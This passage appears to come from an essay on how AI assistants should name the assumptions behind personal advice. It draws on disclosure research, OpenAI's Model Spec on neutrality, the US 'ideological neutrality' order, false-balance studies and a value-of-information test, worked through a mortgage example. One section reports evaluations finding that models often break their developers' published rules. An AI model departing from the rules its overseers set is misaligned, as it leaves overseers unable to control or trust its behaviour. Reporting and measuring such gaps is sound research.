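One reason is that people don't know how much to correct for a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that people would need a "mental model" of how the conflict affects the adviser. Suppose an adviser projects that £10,000 will grow to about £26,500 in 20 years, and discloses a commission on the fund. The client can't tell whether the commission has made the projection slightly optimistic or completely unrealistic.

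The adviser could instead explain that the projection assumes a return of 5% a year, and that the total would be about £18,100 at 3%. The client would then know how much the assumption matters without having to guess at the adviser's motives. A conditional recommendation can likewise show how advice depends on an assumption, as in "Invest it, but if you'll need the money within five years, keep it in savings."

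This helps only if the client can tell which alternative applies. People usually know when they will need their money, but few have good grounds for judging whether shares will return 3% or 5%. They may also stay too close to the first figure they see, which is called *anchoring*. Cain describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated. Their guesses tended towards the number they had calculated, although it was obviously irrelevant. A client who sees £26,500 first may therefore still expect roughly that much after hearing that it depends on an uncertain forecast. Showing both totals together might reduce the problem.

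The pressure to comply should be weaker too. A client who is told "This assumes you won't need the money for ten years" isn't being asked for a favour, and can reply "Actually, I will" without accusing anyone of corruption. People also usually read a chatbot's answer in private and can take their time, both of which reduced the pressure in the die-roll experiments.

Moral licensing is a more serious concern. An adviser who writes "This assumes you can tolerate losses" may feel free to recommend a riskier fund and blame the client if it loses money. Something similar can happen with a chatbot even if it feels no guilt, because a developer who treats a caveat as enough protection for users may put less effort into making the recommendation suitable. The homeowner would then have to catch mistakes that the assistant could have avoided by asking about their job.

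Sellers can also choose flattering assumptions. At 7% a year, the same £10,000 would grow to about £38,700, and a seller who states the 7% has disclosed the assumption accurately. So it also matters whether a broker has a reasonable basis for the projection. Disclosing both the commission and the forecast would be more useful than disclosing either alone, because the client would have a reason to be suspicious, from the commission, and a specific forecast to check.

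An experiment on fund advertisements provides some evidence that specific warnings work better than vague ones. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the standard US warning that past returns don't guarantee future results. It had no effect on people's willingness to invest or on the returns they expected. A stronger warning, that high returns generally don't last, was much more effective. The standard warning still allows that past returns may be a good guide to future ones, while the stronger one contradicts the premise that makes the advertisement persuasive. However, the experiment tested whether warnings in advertisements could correct a factual belief, not whether people receiving personal advice would question a premise about their own lives.

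### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure much more generally in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that lawmakers favour it because it seems cheap and respects people's freedom to choose, but it rarely leads to better decisions. Many people dislike making complicated choices and don't read the disclosures, and those who do often lack the background knowledge to use them.

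Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simpler disclosure forms wouldn't solve the problem, because people get too many of them to read. Someone might read one clear page about a mortgage, but nobody has time for a page about every purchase, website and medical appointment. Each disclosure can still look reasonable to the regulator that requires it.

Firms also have an incentive to comply in ways that protect themselves. Cain quotes a notice from the brokerage Charles Schwab warning that the firm, its employees, directors or consultants, or their clients, might own the investments discussed, and that Schwab might trade in them or do business with the companies concerned. The notice covers almost every possible conflict, but readers can't learn from it whether any of them exists. A law requiring AI assistants to disclose their assumptions could easily produce a similar notice, such as "This answer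 may rely on assumptions about your circumstances."

One reply is that disclosure can work even if few people read it, because it changes how firms behave. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on public information, such as health and safety warnings, which found that the benefits are more likely to come from how the disclosing organisations respond than from how the recipients do. A company might remove a harmful ingredient to avoid listing it. The coin-jar experiment shows that disclosure can also make behaviour worse, but its advisers had no way to give up their conflict of interest, whereas an AI developer can change its assistant. If a developer had to publish the forecasts its assistant uses, for example, critics could challenge an unrealistic one on behalf of users who never read it.

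People can learn from some kinds of disclosure, even though many forms have failed. Trials of medical decision aids found that they clearly improved patients' knowledge. Those aids address a choice the patient is facing, whereas Form CRS describes a firm's services and conflicts in general terms. A premise stated in an assistant's recommendation is closer to a decision aid in this respect.

Another defence of disclosure is that people deserve accurate information even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Loewenstein and colleagues take this view, and they doubt that more information usually does improve decisions. If an adviser's silence would mislead a client, the adviser has a reason to speak even if the client will probably make the same choice. This defence is weaker for long forms, because a warning that nobody reads doesn't correct a false impression.

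Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that people generally want advice rather than data. If a homeowner asks an assistant what to do with £300, "Invest it, unless you'll need the money within five years" gives them advice without leaving them to work out the answer. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about the number of disclosures still applies. Someone who asks an assistant 50 questions a week and gets three assumptions with every answer would have 150 to read, and would probably soon start skipping them all, including the one about their job.

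## Neutrality as an alternative to stating premises

When the homeowner asks whether to invest £300 a month or pay off the mortgage early, an assistant can avoid relying on a contested premise by recommending neither. It could explain that shares have tended to earn more but overpaying gives a certain return, then let the homeowner choose. OpenAI makes this kind of neutrality the default for many moral and political questions, and the US government requires a version of it from companies that sell language models to federal agencies.

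### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's rules on neutrality are in its Model Spec, which the company calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its announcement of an earlier revision, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says models should help users "make their own best decisions".

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) bars OpenAI's models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda. Steering can include concealing relevant facts, emphasising or omitting certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic. OpenAI counts refusal as an agenda because refusing tacitly endorses the status quo.

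The same version tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. What this means depends on the question:

- If the question is factual, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support.
- If it is a matter of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is nice, the assistant should chat about it and respect the user's preference.
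- If it is a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for serious human rights violations, so the assistant should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" on questions with no valid opposing view. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should just say yes.

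In a more everyday example from OpenAI, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. In the approved answer, the assistant explains that adopting can save a life and often costs less, while a reputable breeder offers a dog with known traits and health history. It suggests adoption for someone who wants to give a dog a home, and a breeder for someone with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. OpenAI rejects an answer that calls adoption "often considered the better choice" and argues for it on ethical grounds, because the moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons for using a breeder.

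The approved answer is more useful than a plain list of pros and cons, because the user learns which priorities favour which option. But by matching dogs to buyers, it still relies on the contested premise that the buyer's needs settle the matter. Someone who thinks it is wrong to buy a puppy while shelters are killing healthy dogs would disagree. The rejected answer at least mentions that many shelter animals face euthanasia.

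On legal, medical and financial matters, OpenAI also wants the assistant to give information with a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In the approved answer to a user who asks about buying shares in a company called Acme, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice but adds that index funds serve most people's financial goals better than individual shares do. This is effectively a recommendation, and it depends on the unstated premise that the user's goals are like most people's. It could mislead someone who has expensive debts or will need the money next year.

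OpenAI's definition of lying includes lying by omission, or deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Under another rule, an assistant that is unsure of the user's intent, values or situation can ask a question, state its assumptions, or make an informed guess and explain what would improve the answer. OpenAI says trivial questions can waste people's time, so it may be better to state an assumption the user can correct. For example, if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester.

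According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, including those from the user, as in "Since shares never fall for long, how much should I invest?" On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

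Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, models should still approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach.

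### Where the rules pull apart

The mortgage question doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's three types. If the assistant treats it as factual, it may recommend shares because of their past returns without mentioning certainty. If the assistant treats it like a moral question, it will recommend nothing. The rule on financial advice also discourages a recommendation, but under the rule on missing information, the assistant should attempt an answer in most cases and say what would improve it.

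Neutrality can also conflict with the ban on lying by omission. Suppose the homeowner mentions owing £4,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. Clearing that debt first makes sense under almost any view of risk. An assistant that evenly described the merits of shares and mortgage payments would withhold the most useful thing it could tell them.

The same problem arises with personal questions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who isn't sure they like their boyfriend anymore and asks whether to break up with him. It approves of answering "Only you can decide what's right for you" and then asking when things changed, and it rejects "Honestly? Yes." Withholding a verdict is sensible when the assistant knows so little. But if the user had said that their boyfriend hit them, a balanced account of staying and leaving would make the choice seem closer than it is.

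OpenAI's definition of lying by omission also fits empirical premises better than value premises. Whether the homeowner's job is secure is plainly part of "the truth". How much weight certainty deserves is harder to describe that way, although the homeowner may form a false belief that the advice suits their priorities. A developer could therefore argue that an assistant obeys the rule against lying by omission even if it never mentions a value premise.

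The 2025 Spec gives rules different levels of authority, which determine what can override them. Users and developers can override the rules on objectivity and lying only with explicit instructions. The rule on stating assumptions is a "guideline", the weakest level, so hints from the context can override it. If a user seems to be in a hurry, the assistant could stop stating its assumptions without being told to.

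Another of OpenAI's guidelines suggests a fix. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This is close to the test for a decisive premise. If OpenAI applied the guideline to values as well as uncertain facts, the assistant would tell the homeowner that its advice depends on how much they mind a loss.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can instruct the assistant to take a point of view instead of staying neutral. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It applies a stricter rule to its own consumer products, where other companies must not customise the assistant in ways that introduce biases or omissions that stop users from forming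 informed opinions.

The October 2026 version deals more directly with the gap between what people ask for and what they care about. Mowshowitz quotes a passage where OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. This is closer to stating a premise than to staying neutral, because the assistant raises a consideration and the user judges it. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the revision because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

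### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested how well models follow their developers' published rules. Their program split each company's rules into separate statements, wrote prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A company's models sometimes failed even when another of its own models was the judge, which is a lenient test because the two models could share the same blind spots.

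Conflicting rules cause more failures. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios in which they had to favour one legitimate value over another. The models gave sharply different answers in more than 70,000 scenarios. Where models disagreed most, OpenAI's models were also much more likely to break the company's Spec frequently. An assistant faces this kind of conflict when it must choose between giving a clear recommendation and respecting the homeowner's own priorities.

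OpenAI reports better results, but only for politics. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it asked its models roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to highly charged. It checked the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or refusing to engage. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. However, OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, and a model graded the answers. The low rate also partly reflects how rarely people ask political questions, and the test didn't look for value premises in ordinary advice about money or relationships.

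Whether people want models to follow these rules is a separate question. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their preferences with the Spec. It found broad agreement, and its September 2025 update changed parts of the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Broad agreement is useful evidence for choosing a default, but it can't show that the default suits a particular user.

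### The US government's rule

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

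That exception makes the rule partly a disclosure rule, since a developer can keep an ideological judgment in its model if users can easily find out about it. Under the order, developers can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications, its evaluations, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

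The rule would do little for the homeowner, even if it applied to consumer chatbots. It covers only intentional judgments, and a developer may never have decided how its model should weigh certainty. Its disclosures can also appear far from the advice they relate to. A user could work out from a long specification that the assistant favours growth, but few would do so before asking about £300.

The order also shows how hard it is to write a neutral rule about neutrality. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which many Americans consider a matter of basic fairness. A supporter of the order could reply that the rule bans slants of every kind and that the example reflects a real problem with earlier models. But under the order, models are supposed to be neutral on questions like whether diversity, equity and inclusion is dogma or fairness.

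### Whether neutrality is possible

A common objection to neutrality is that every default reflects values. An assistant that presents both sides has still decided that the question is open, which sides to include, which to put first, and what to call them. In the audits of everyday tasks, reordering the options was enough to change what models chose, and a reader may be just as sensitive to which argument comes first.

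Fisher, Appel and colleagues accept this objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), but argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. They borrow Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A referee who makes small mistakes in both directions is more neutral than one who has bet on the match. Their suggested methods include declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and disclosing any slant that remains. Declining avoids taking sides but leaves the user without an answer, and disclosing a slant is useful only if the developer knows what it is.

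Researchers need a way to measure neutrality before they can say that one answer is more neutral than another. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a practical definition, which its researcher Jonathan Stray calls "maximum equal approval". People on each side of a controversy should approve of the answer equally, and as much as possible. The invented figures below illustrate this standard for the question of whether to raise taxes on the wealthy.

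| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the case for higher taxes | 85% | 20% |
| Gives the strongest case for each side | 65% | 65% |
| Declines to discuss it | 15% | 15% |

The first answer has the highest approval from any group but fails the test of equality. The refusal passes, but the second answer is just as balanced and far more popular, so it is the most neutral of the three. Developers can measure neutrality this way with a survey, and can explain why refusing to answer is a poor form of it without relying on anyone's view about taxes.

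The definition works less well when one side is wrong about the facts. If half the people surveyed believed that vaccines cause autism, a vague answer might win more equal approval than a true one. Someone first has to decide which parts of a question are open. The definition also requires sides to survey. The homeowner's choice doesn't divide the country into camps, and an answer that savers and investors like equally could still be useless to someone about to lose their job.

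Another approach is to let users choose a point of view. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, prefers this explicit choice to quiet personalisation. His research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer shows why a single default may satisfy few people. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), about 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. People saw less slant in the answers when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

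With quiet personalisation, an assistant infers a user's politics from past conversations and adjusts its answers to suit. The user gets agreeable answers without knowing that a neighbour who asked the same question got different ones. If users pick the slant themselves in a setting, they know it is there and can switch it off. But most people never change a setting, so the developer still has to choose a default. People may also choose a slant that protects them from facts they dislike, which is a reason to let the setting change value premises but not empirical ones.

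OpenAI's new guidance on context makes this choice more pressing. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling the model to use what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" where possible. That is harmless when the assistant leaves out meat recipes for someone it remembers is vegetarian, but riskier when the information may have changed, as with the homeowner's old worry about debt.

### False balance

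Presenting both sides can also give people a false picture of the evidence, a problem journalists have faced for decades. If a news report quotes one scientist who accepts human-caused climate change and one who doesn't, readers can easily conclude that scientists are evenly divided, even if both quotes are accurate.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke tested the effect of balanced coverage using the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They assigned 327 people to read a news article that gave both sides, only the case for a link, only the case against one, or something unrelated. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts disagreed. Their belief that experts were divided appeared to explain why they were less certain.

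Telling people how many experts are on each side may not prevent balanced quotation from distorting their view of the consensus. In the experiments in Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), everyone saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each position, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

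This is a serious problem for an assistant that tries to be both balanced and accurate. It might write "Nearly all economists reject this, but here is the best argument on each side", and the two arguments could still leave a stronger impression than the words "nearly all". *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) had more encouraging results. It found that statements about the weight of the evidence could reduce the effect of false balance in reports on climate change. Together, the two studies suggest that such a statement helps but may not fully undo the effect of giving both sides equal space.

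None of these experiments used a chatbot. Someone talking to an assistant can ask how many experts hold a particular view, and the reply might correct the impression, but an even-handed first answer gives them little reason to ask.

OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in its October 2025 Spec, which told its models to give each position attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures agree on many questions, but they conflict when the evidence is clear and the public is divided. A belief held by 40% of the public and almost no researchers would get a large share of the answer if weighted by acceptance, but only a sentence if weighted by evidence. For factual questions, the Spec's emphasis on scientific support should resolve the conflict. It is less clear what the assistant should do when a moral question contains a disputed fact, such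 as whether a particular punishment deters crime.

A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the model distinguish empirical claims from value judgments and tell the user when a disagreement is about values, instead of presenting "both sides". On the death penalty, for example, it could say how strong the evidence on deterrence is and stay neutral only on whether a state should ever execute anyone. This avoids giving weak evidence equal time, although some words, such as "cruel", will still mix empirical claims with value judgments.

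### Which disputes call for neutrality

Neutrality suits questions on which informed people would still disagree after settling the facts, especially questions about what everyone should do, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. An assistant can't find the answer by learning more about the user's circumstances, and if it took a side, it would press the same view on everyone who asked. It should present the main positions fairly and take a side only if the user asks it to.

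When experts disagree about a fact, the assistant should report the dispute in proportion to the evidence, but it can sometimes still make a recommendation. If half of forecasters expect shares to return 4% a year and the other half expect 6%, investing may be better than paying off a 2% mortgage early under either forecast. With a 5% mortgage, the better choice could depend on which forecast is right, so the homeowner needs to know that forecasters disagree.

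An AI assistant shouldn't treat a question neutrally just because the public disagrees about it. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant should say that they don't, however many people believe otherwise.

Neutrality is also a poor response to a premise that only this user is likely to reject. The homeowner has asked about their own money, and they know things that would settle the question, such as whether they could sleep after a loss. If the assistant withholds a recommendation, they have to work out how their circumstances affect the choice. By making a conditional recommendation, the assistant can do that work for them and leave the value judgment to them.

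Some questions are both public and personal. A user whose dying father has asked about assisted death may want to know whether it is wrong to help him. The assistant can stay neutral on whether the law should allow it, but it should be definite about what the law is where they live and what palliative care could offer him. It can also ask whether the user's doubts are about the act itself or about whether their father really wants this. If the doubts are about his wishes, the user may need to talk to him more than to hear both sides of the public debate.

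## Which premises to name, and how

Mortgage advice depends on many premises, but a homeowner asking about £300 a month will probably take in only one or two, so the assistant has to rank the premises. Decision theorists rank information by its *value*, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the person making it has that information first.

### A test for naming a premise

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this idea to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. Their agent works as follows:

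1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the best expected result, given those probabilities.
3. It predicts how the user might answer a question and finds the best action after each answer.
4. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time and effort.

The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. The researchers could score each of these tasks against a known answer, which nobody can do for a mortgage decision. People seem to make a similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their clarifying questions as a balance between the regret they expect from acting too soon and the burden of asking.

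The same reasoning applies to telling the user something. Naming a premise improves the outcome only if the user rejects it and then makes a better choice, so the assistant should name a premise when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *k*

- *p* is the chance that the user would reject the premise if they saw it and knew about any serious dispute over it.
- *s* is the chance that a user who rejects it would then choose differently.
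- *L* is the loss they would avoid by choosing differently.
- *k* is the cost of the user's attention.

Defining *p* this way means that the test also covers forecasts that experts dispute but the user has never thought to question.

To estimate *p*, an assistant can start with surveys. In the battery task, for example, three in ten people wouldn't pay extra for privacy. It can then adjust the figure for what this user has said. Dong and colleagues have the model state its own probabilities, but doctors who had met their patients still badly misjudged what they cared about, so an assistant that knows little about a user should stay close to the survey figure. (GRADE panels make a similar estimate when they label a recommendation weak.)

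The reversal test helps estimate *s*, because it shows whether the assistant's recommendation changes when the premise does. But the user may not act on that change. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people received AI advice that contained faulty passages. They kept 24% of the passages whose faults they later said they had noticed.

The loss *L* can be in money, time or health. For a value premise, the assistant has to measure the loss by the user's priorities, since by its own priorities there would be no loss.

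Reading time adds little to *k*. A 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, which is worth about 2p to someone who values an hour at £20. The larger cost is that each extra premise makes the others easier to miss. If a trivial caveat made the homeowner 1% less likely to notice a premise worth £1,000, it would cost them £10.

Even the battery recommendation passes this test. If the three in ten people who reject the privacy premise would all buy the cheaper battery, naming the premise saves an average of 75 cents per person. That justifies a few words, such as "it costs $2.50 more, but the shop doesn't sell your data".

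### The mortgage example

Suppose the homeowner's mortgage charges 4.5% and the assistant expects shares to return 6% a year. The table shows what £300 a month would be worth after 20 years, with monthly compounding and before tax and fees.

| Use of the money | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Shares returning 6% | £138,600 |
| Mortgage overpayments at 4.5% | £116,400 |
| Shares returning 4% | £110,000 |

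The figure for overpayments assumes that each payment saves 4.5% a year until the 20 years are up, so it is correct only if the loan lasts that long at the same rate.

Investing leaves the homeowner £22,200 better off than overpaying if shares return 6%, and £6,400 worse off if they return 4%. The forecast is therefore a decisive premise. Suppose the homeowner has a 0.3 chance of expecting 4% instead, and someone who expects 4% has a 0.6 chance of switching to overpaying. Naming the forecast is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 × £6,400, or about £1,150.

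This sum assumes that the homeowner is right. If shares do return 6%, a homeowner who switches loses £22,200. When the only possible returns are 4% and 6%, switching pays on average only if the homeowner's forecast is right at least 78% of the time. An assistant with a sound forecast could therefore do harm by inviting people to overrule that forecast.

The assistant can reduce this risk by giving the break-even point: "Investing leaves you better off if shares return more than 4.5% a year after charges. I expect about 6%, but forecasters disagree." A homeowner whose fund has unusually high charges can use this figure to correct the advice, while one who is merely pessimistic about shares gets less encouragement to switch. Honesty is also a reason to mention a disputed forecast, however the calculation turns out.

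An assistant doesn't need to mention a small difference in fund fees. If the fund charged 0.1 percentage points more, the homeowner would end up with about £137,000, which is £1,600 less but still far more than they would save by overpaying. Since the difference wouldn't change the choice, *s* is zero. The same difference would decide the choice if the homeowner had asked which of two otherwise identical funds to buy.

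The totals leave out the value premise about certainty, because they count a forecast of £138,600 as equal to the same amount in the bank. A homeowner who accepts the forecast should still overpay if certainty is worth more than £22,200 to them. Suppose a quarter of homeowners value certainty at £30,000. For them, investing is £7,800 worse than overpaying. If 80% of them would switch when an assistant named the premise, naming it is worth about £1,560 per homeowner, averaged over all homeowners.

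The table compares four premises. All the chances are invented, and so is the £5,000 loss from having to sell shares at a bad time after losing a job.

| Premise | Chance of rejection | Chance of switching | Loss avoided | Value of naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty is worth less than £22,200 | 0.25 | 0.8 | £7,800 | £1,560 |
| Shares will return about 6% | 0.3 | 0.6 | £6,400 | £1,150 at most |
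| The job is secure | 0.1 | 0.9 | £5,000 | £450 |
| The fund doesn't charge 0.1 points more | 0.5 | 0 | None | £0 |

The assistant could get these chances badly wrong and still reach the right decision. If only one homeowner in 20 valued certainty at £30,000, naming that premise would still be worth about £310, far more than the time it takes to read a sentence is worth. The estimates matter more for choosing between premises. If there is room for only two, the assistant should usually name certainty and the job, because the homeowner knows more about both than the assistant does. Naming the forecast is useful only if the homeowner's view of the stock market is better than the assistant's.

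Checking premises one at a time can also miss cases where two of them together change the advice. If shares return 5%, investing is still about £6,900 ahead, so the lower forecast alone doesn't change the advice. Valuing certainty at £10,000 doesn't change it either if shares return 6%. But a homeowner who expects 5% and values certainty at £10,000 would be about £3,100 better off overpaying. When two premises are both somewhat doubtful, the assistant should test them together.

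### Two proposals for assistants

Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes a stricter system called "premise governance", for important decisions that are hard to reverse and whose results take a long time to appear. A program outside the language model keeps a record of the premises behind each decision and sorts them into three types:

- *Teleological* premises are about goals, priorities and acceptable risk.
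- *Epistemic* premises are about causes and what is likely to happen.
- *Procedural* premises are about how to make the decision, such as how much evidence is enough.

Teleological and epistemic premises roughly match value and empirical premises. The procedural type is a useful addition. For the homeowner, it would include the premise that past returns are a good enough basis for a forecast.

Each premise also has a status. It starts as a "draft", becomes "contested" if someone challenges it or new evidence conflicts with it, and ends up "committed" or "rejected". A premise can be committed only if the evidence for it meets the user's own standard. The program blocks an important action until every decisive premise behind it is committed. The user can override the block, but the program records that they took the risk.

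Jain illustrates this with a teacher whose pupil scores 85% on physics drills, above the 80% target. The teacher is about to move on to harder material, on the premise that a good drill score shows understanding. But the pupil can't explain why forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The premise becomes contested, and the assistant suggests asking the pupil to explain the idea and solve a new kind of problem. It shows the teacher only the goal, the doubtful premise, its status and the proposed check, because nobody has time to read the full record while working.

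Jain predicts that people using such a system would make equally good decisions in less time and accept bad advice less often, but reports no trials. The rule seems too strict for everyday advice. Nobody can establish what shares will return over 20 years, so the homeowner would have to override the block every time, and would probably start doing so without thinking. Jain also intends the system for experts, who can say what evidence would satisfy them.

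In this system, the user's recorded goals and standards determine which premises are decisive. This makes it harder for an assistant to steer people by attaching caveats only to the option it disfavours.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is much less formal. Forethought, a research group, drafted text that developers could add to their models' written rules. It says the work took a couple of days and calls its conclusions "very tentative". Under the draft, an assistant should give a recommendation when it has enough context. It should also raise important considerations the user has missed, more readily when the stakes are high and the user is likely to be receptive.

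In one of Forethought's invented conversations, a senior executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power between teams. The assistant leans towards giving more to the team working on alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It admits that this is partly because it thinks alignment research could benefit society, not only because of the company's near-term interests. The executive dismisses the team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to justify giving the team very little. The assistant replies that many experts take the risks seriously, then helps with the request.

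The admission lets the executive reject the premise as well as the recommendation. Without it, they might have thought the assistant was considering only the company's interests. Forethought wrote both sides of the conversation, so the example illustrates good behaviour but doesn't show how often models behave this way.

Forethought also tells the assistant to hold back a consideration if the user might find it "preachy, agenda-driven, or irrelevant". That is sensible for extra considerations, such as suggesting a more charitable career to someone who asked about pay. But it would be a poor rule for premises the advice already depends on, because the users most likely to be annoyed by a value premise are often those who reject it.

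### How to name a premise

The assistant can name the same premise in several ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Clause in the answer | "Invest it, assuming your job is secure." |
| Conditional recommendation | "Invest it if your job is secure. If it isn't, build up your savings first." |
| Question first | "How secure is your job?" |
| Details on request | "Invest it. I can explain what this assumes if you like." |

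Asking a clarifying question first seems the most careful approach, but models used to do this very rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models from the period of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Although most could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Zheng and colleagues show that asking users about their preferences can have a downside. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two of their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Its advice then followed those preferences, but two of every three answers broke one of the firm requirements. For instance, it might recommend a lock the user could install themselves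 but that would arrive in two weeks when they needed it within one.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They were more likely to accept faulty advice if the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). Answering a question about installation seems to have made people feel that the whole subject was settled. The advice also matched their preferences better, which may explain some of the extra trust. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of answering questions.

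A homeowner who tells the assistant that their job is secure may assume that it has considered everything else about their income. The assistant should therefore still state its main premises after asking questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked and which conclusions still depend on assumptions.

If the user can easily correct an answer, a question may be unnecessary. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of answering and waiting for a correction. When corrections were easy to make, it often calculated that asking first added nothing. In a separate test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking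 roughly a fifth as many questions.

This supports naming the premise in the answer, where the user can correct it. But language models played the users in these experiments, with instructions that said what the user wanted, so they could tell when an answer was wrong. Many people in the smart lock experiment missed mistakes even with the requirements in front of them. A correction is likely only if the premise is easy to see and the user knows whether it is true.

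Leaving users to ask for the details is the weakest option. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 US adults to study what people do when Google puts an AI summary above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one, and only about 1% clicked a source within the summary. Sources are different from premises, but people who rarely open a link may also rarely ask what the advice assumes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations also made people much less likely to ask follow-up questions.

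There is little direct evidence on clauses or conditional recommendations, but studies suggest that warnings need to be specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people notice mistakes in AI answers. General warnings that AI can be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors, though few studies have tested them.

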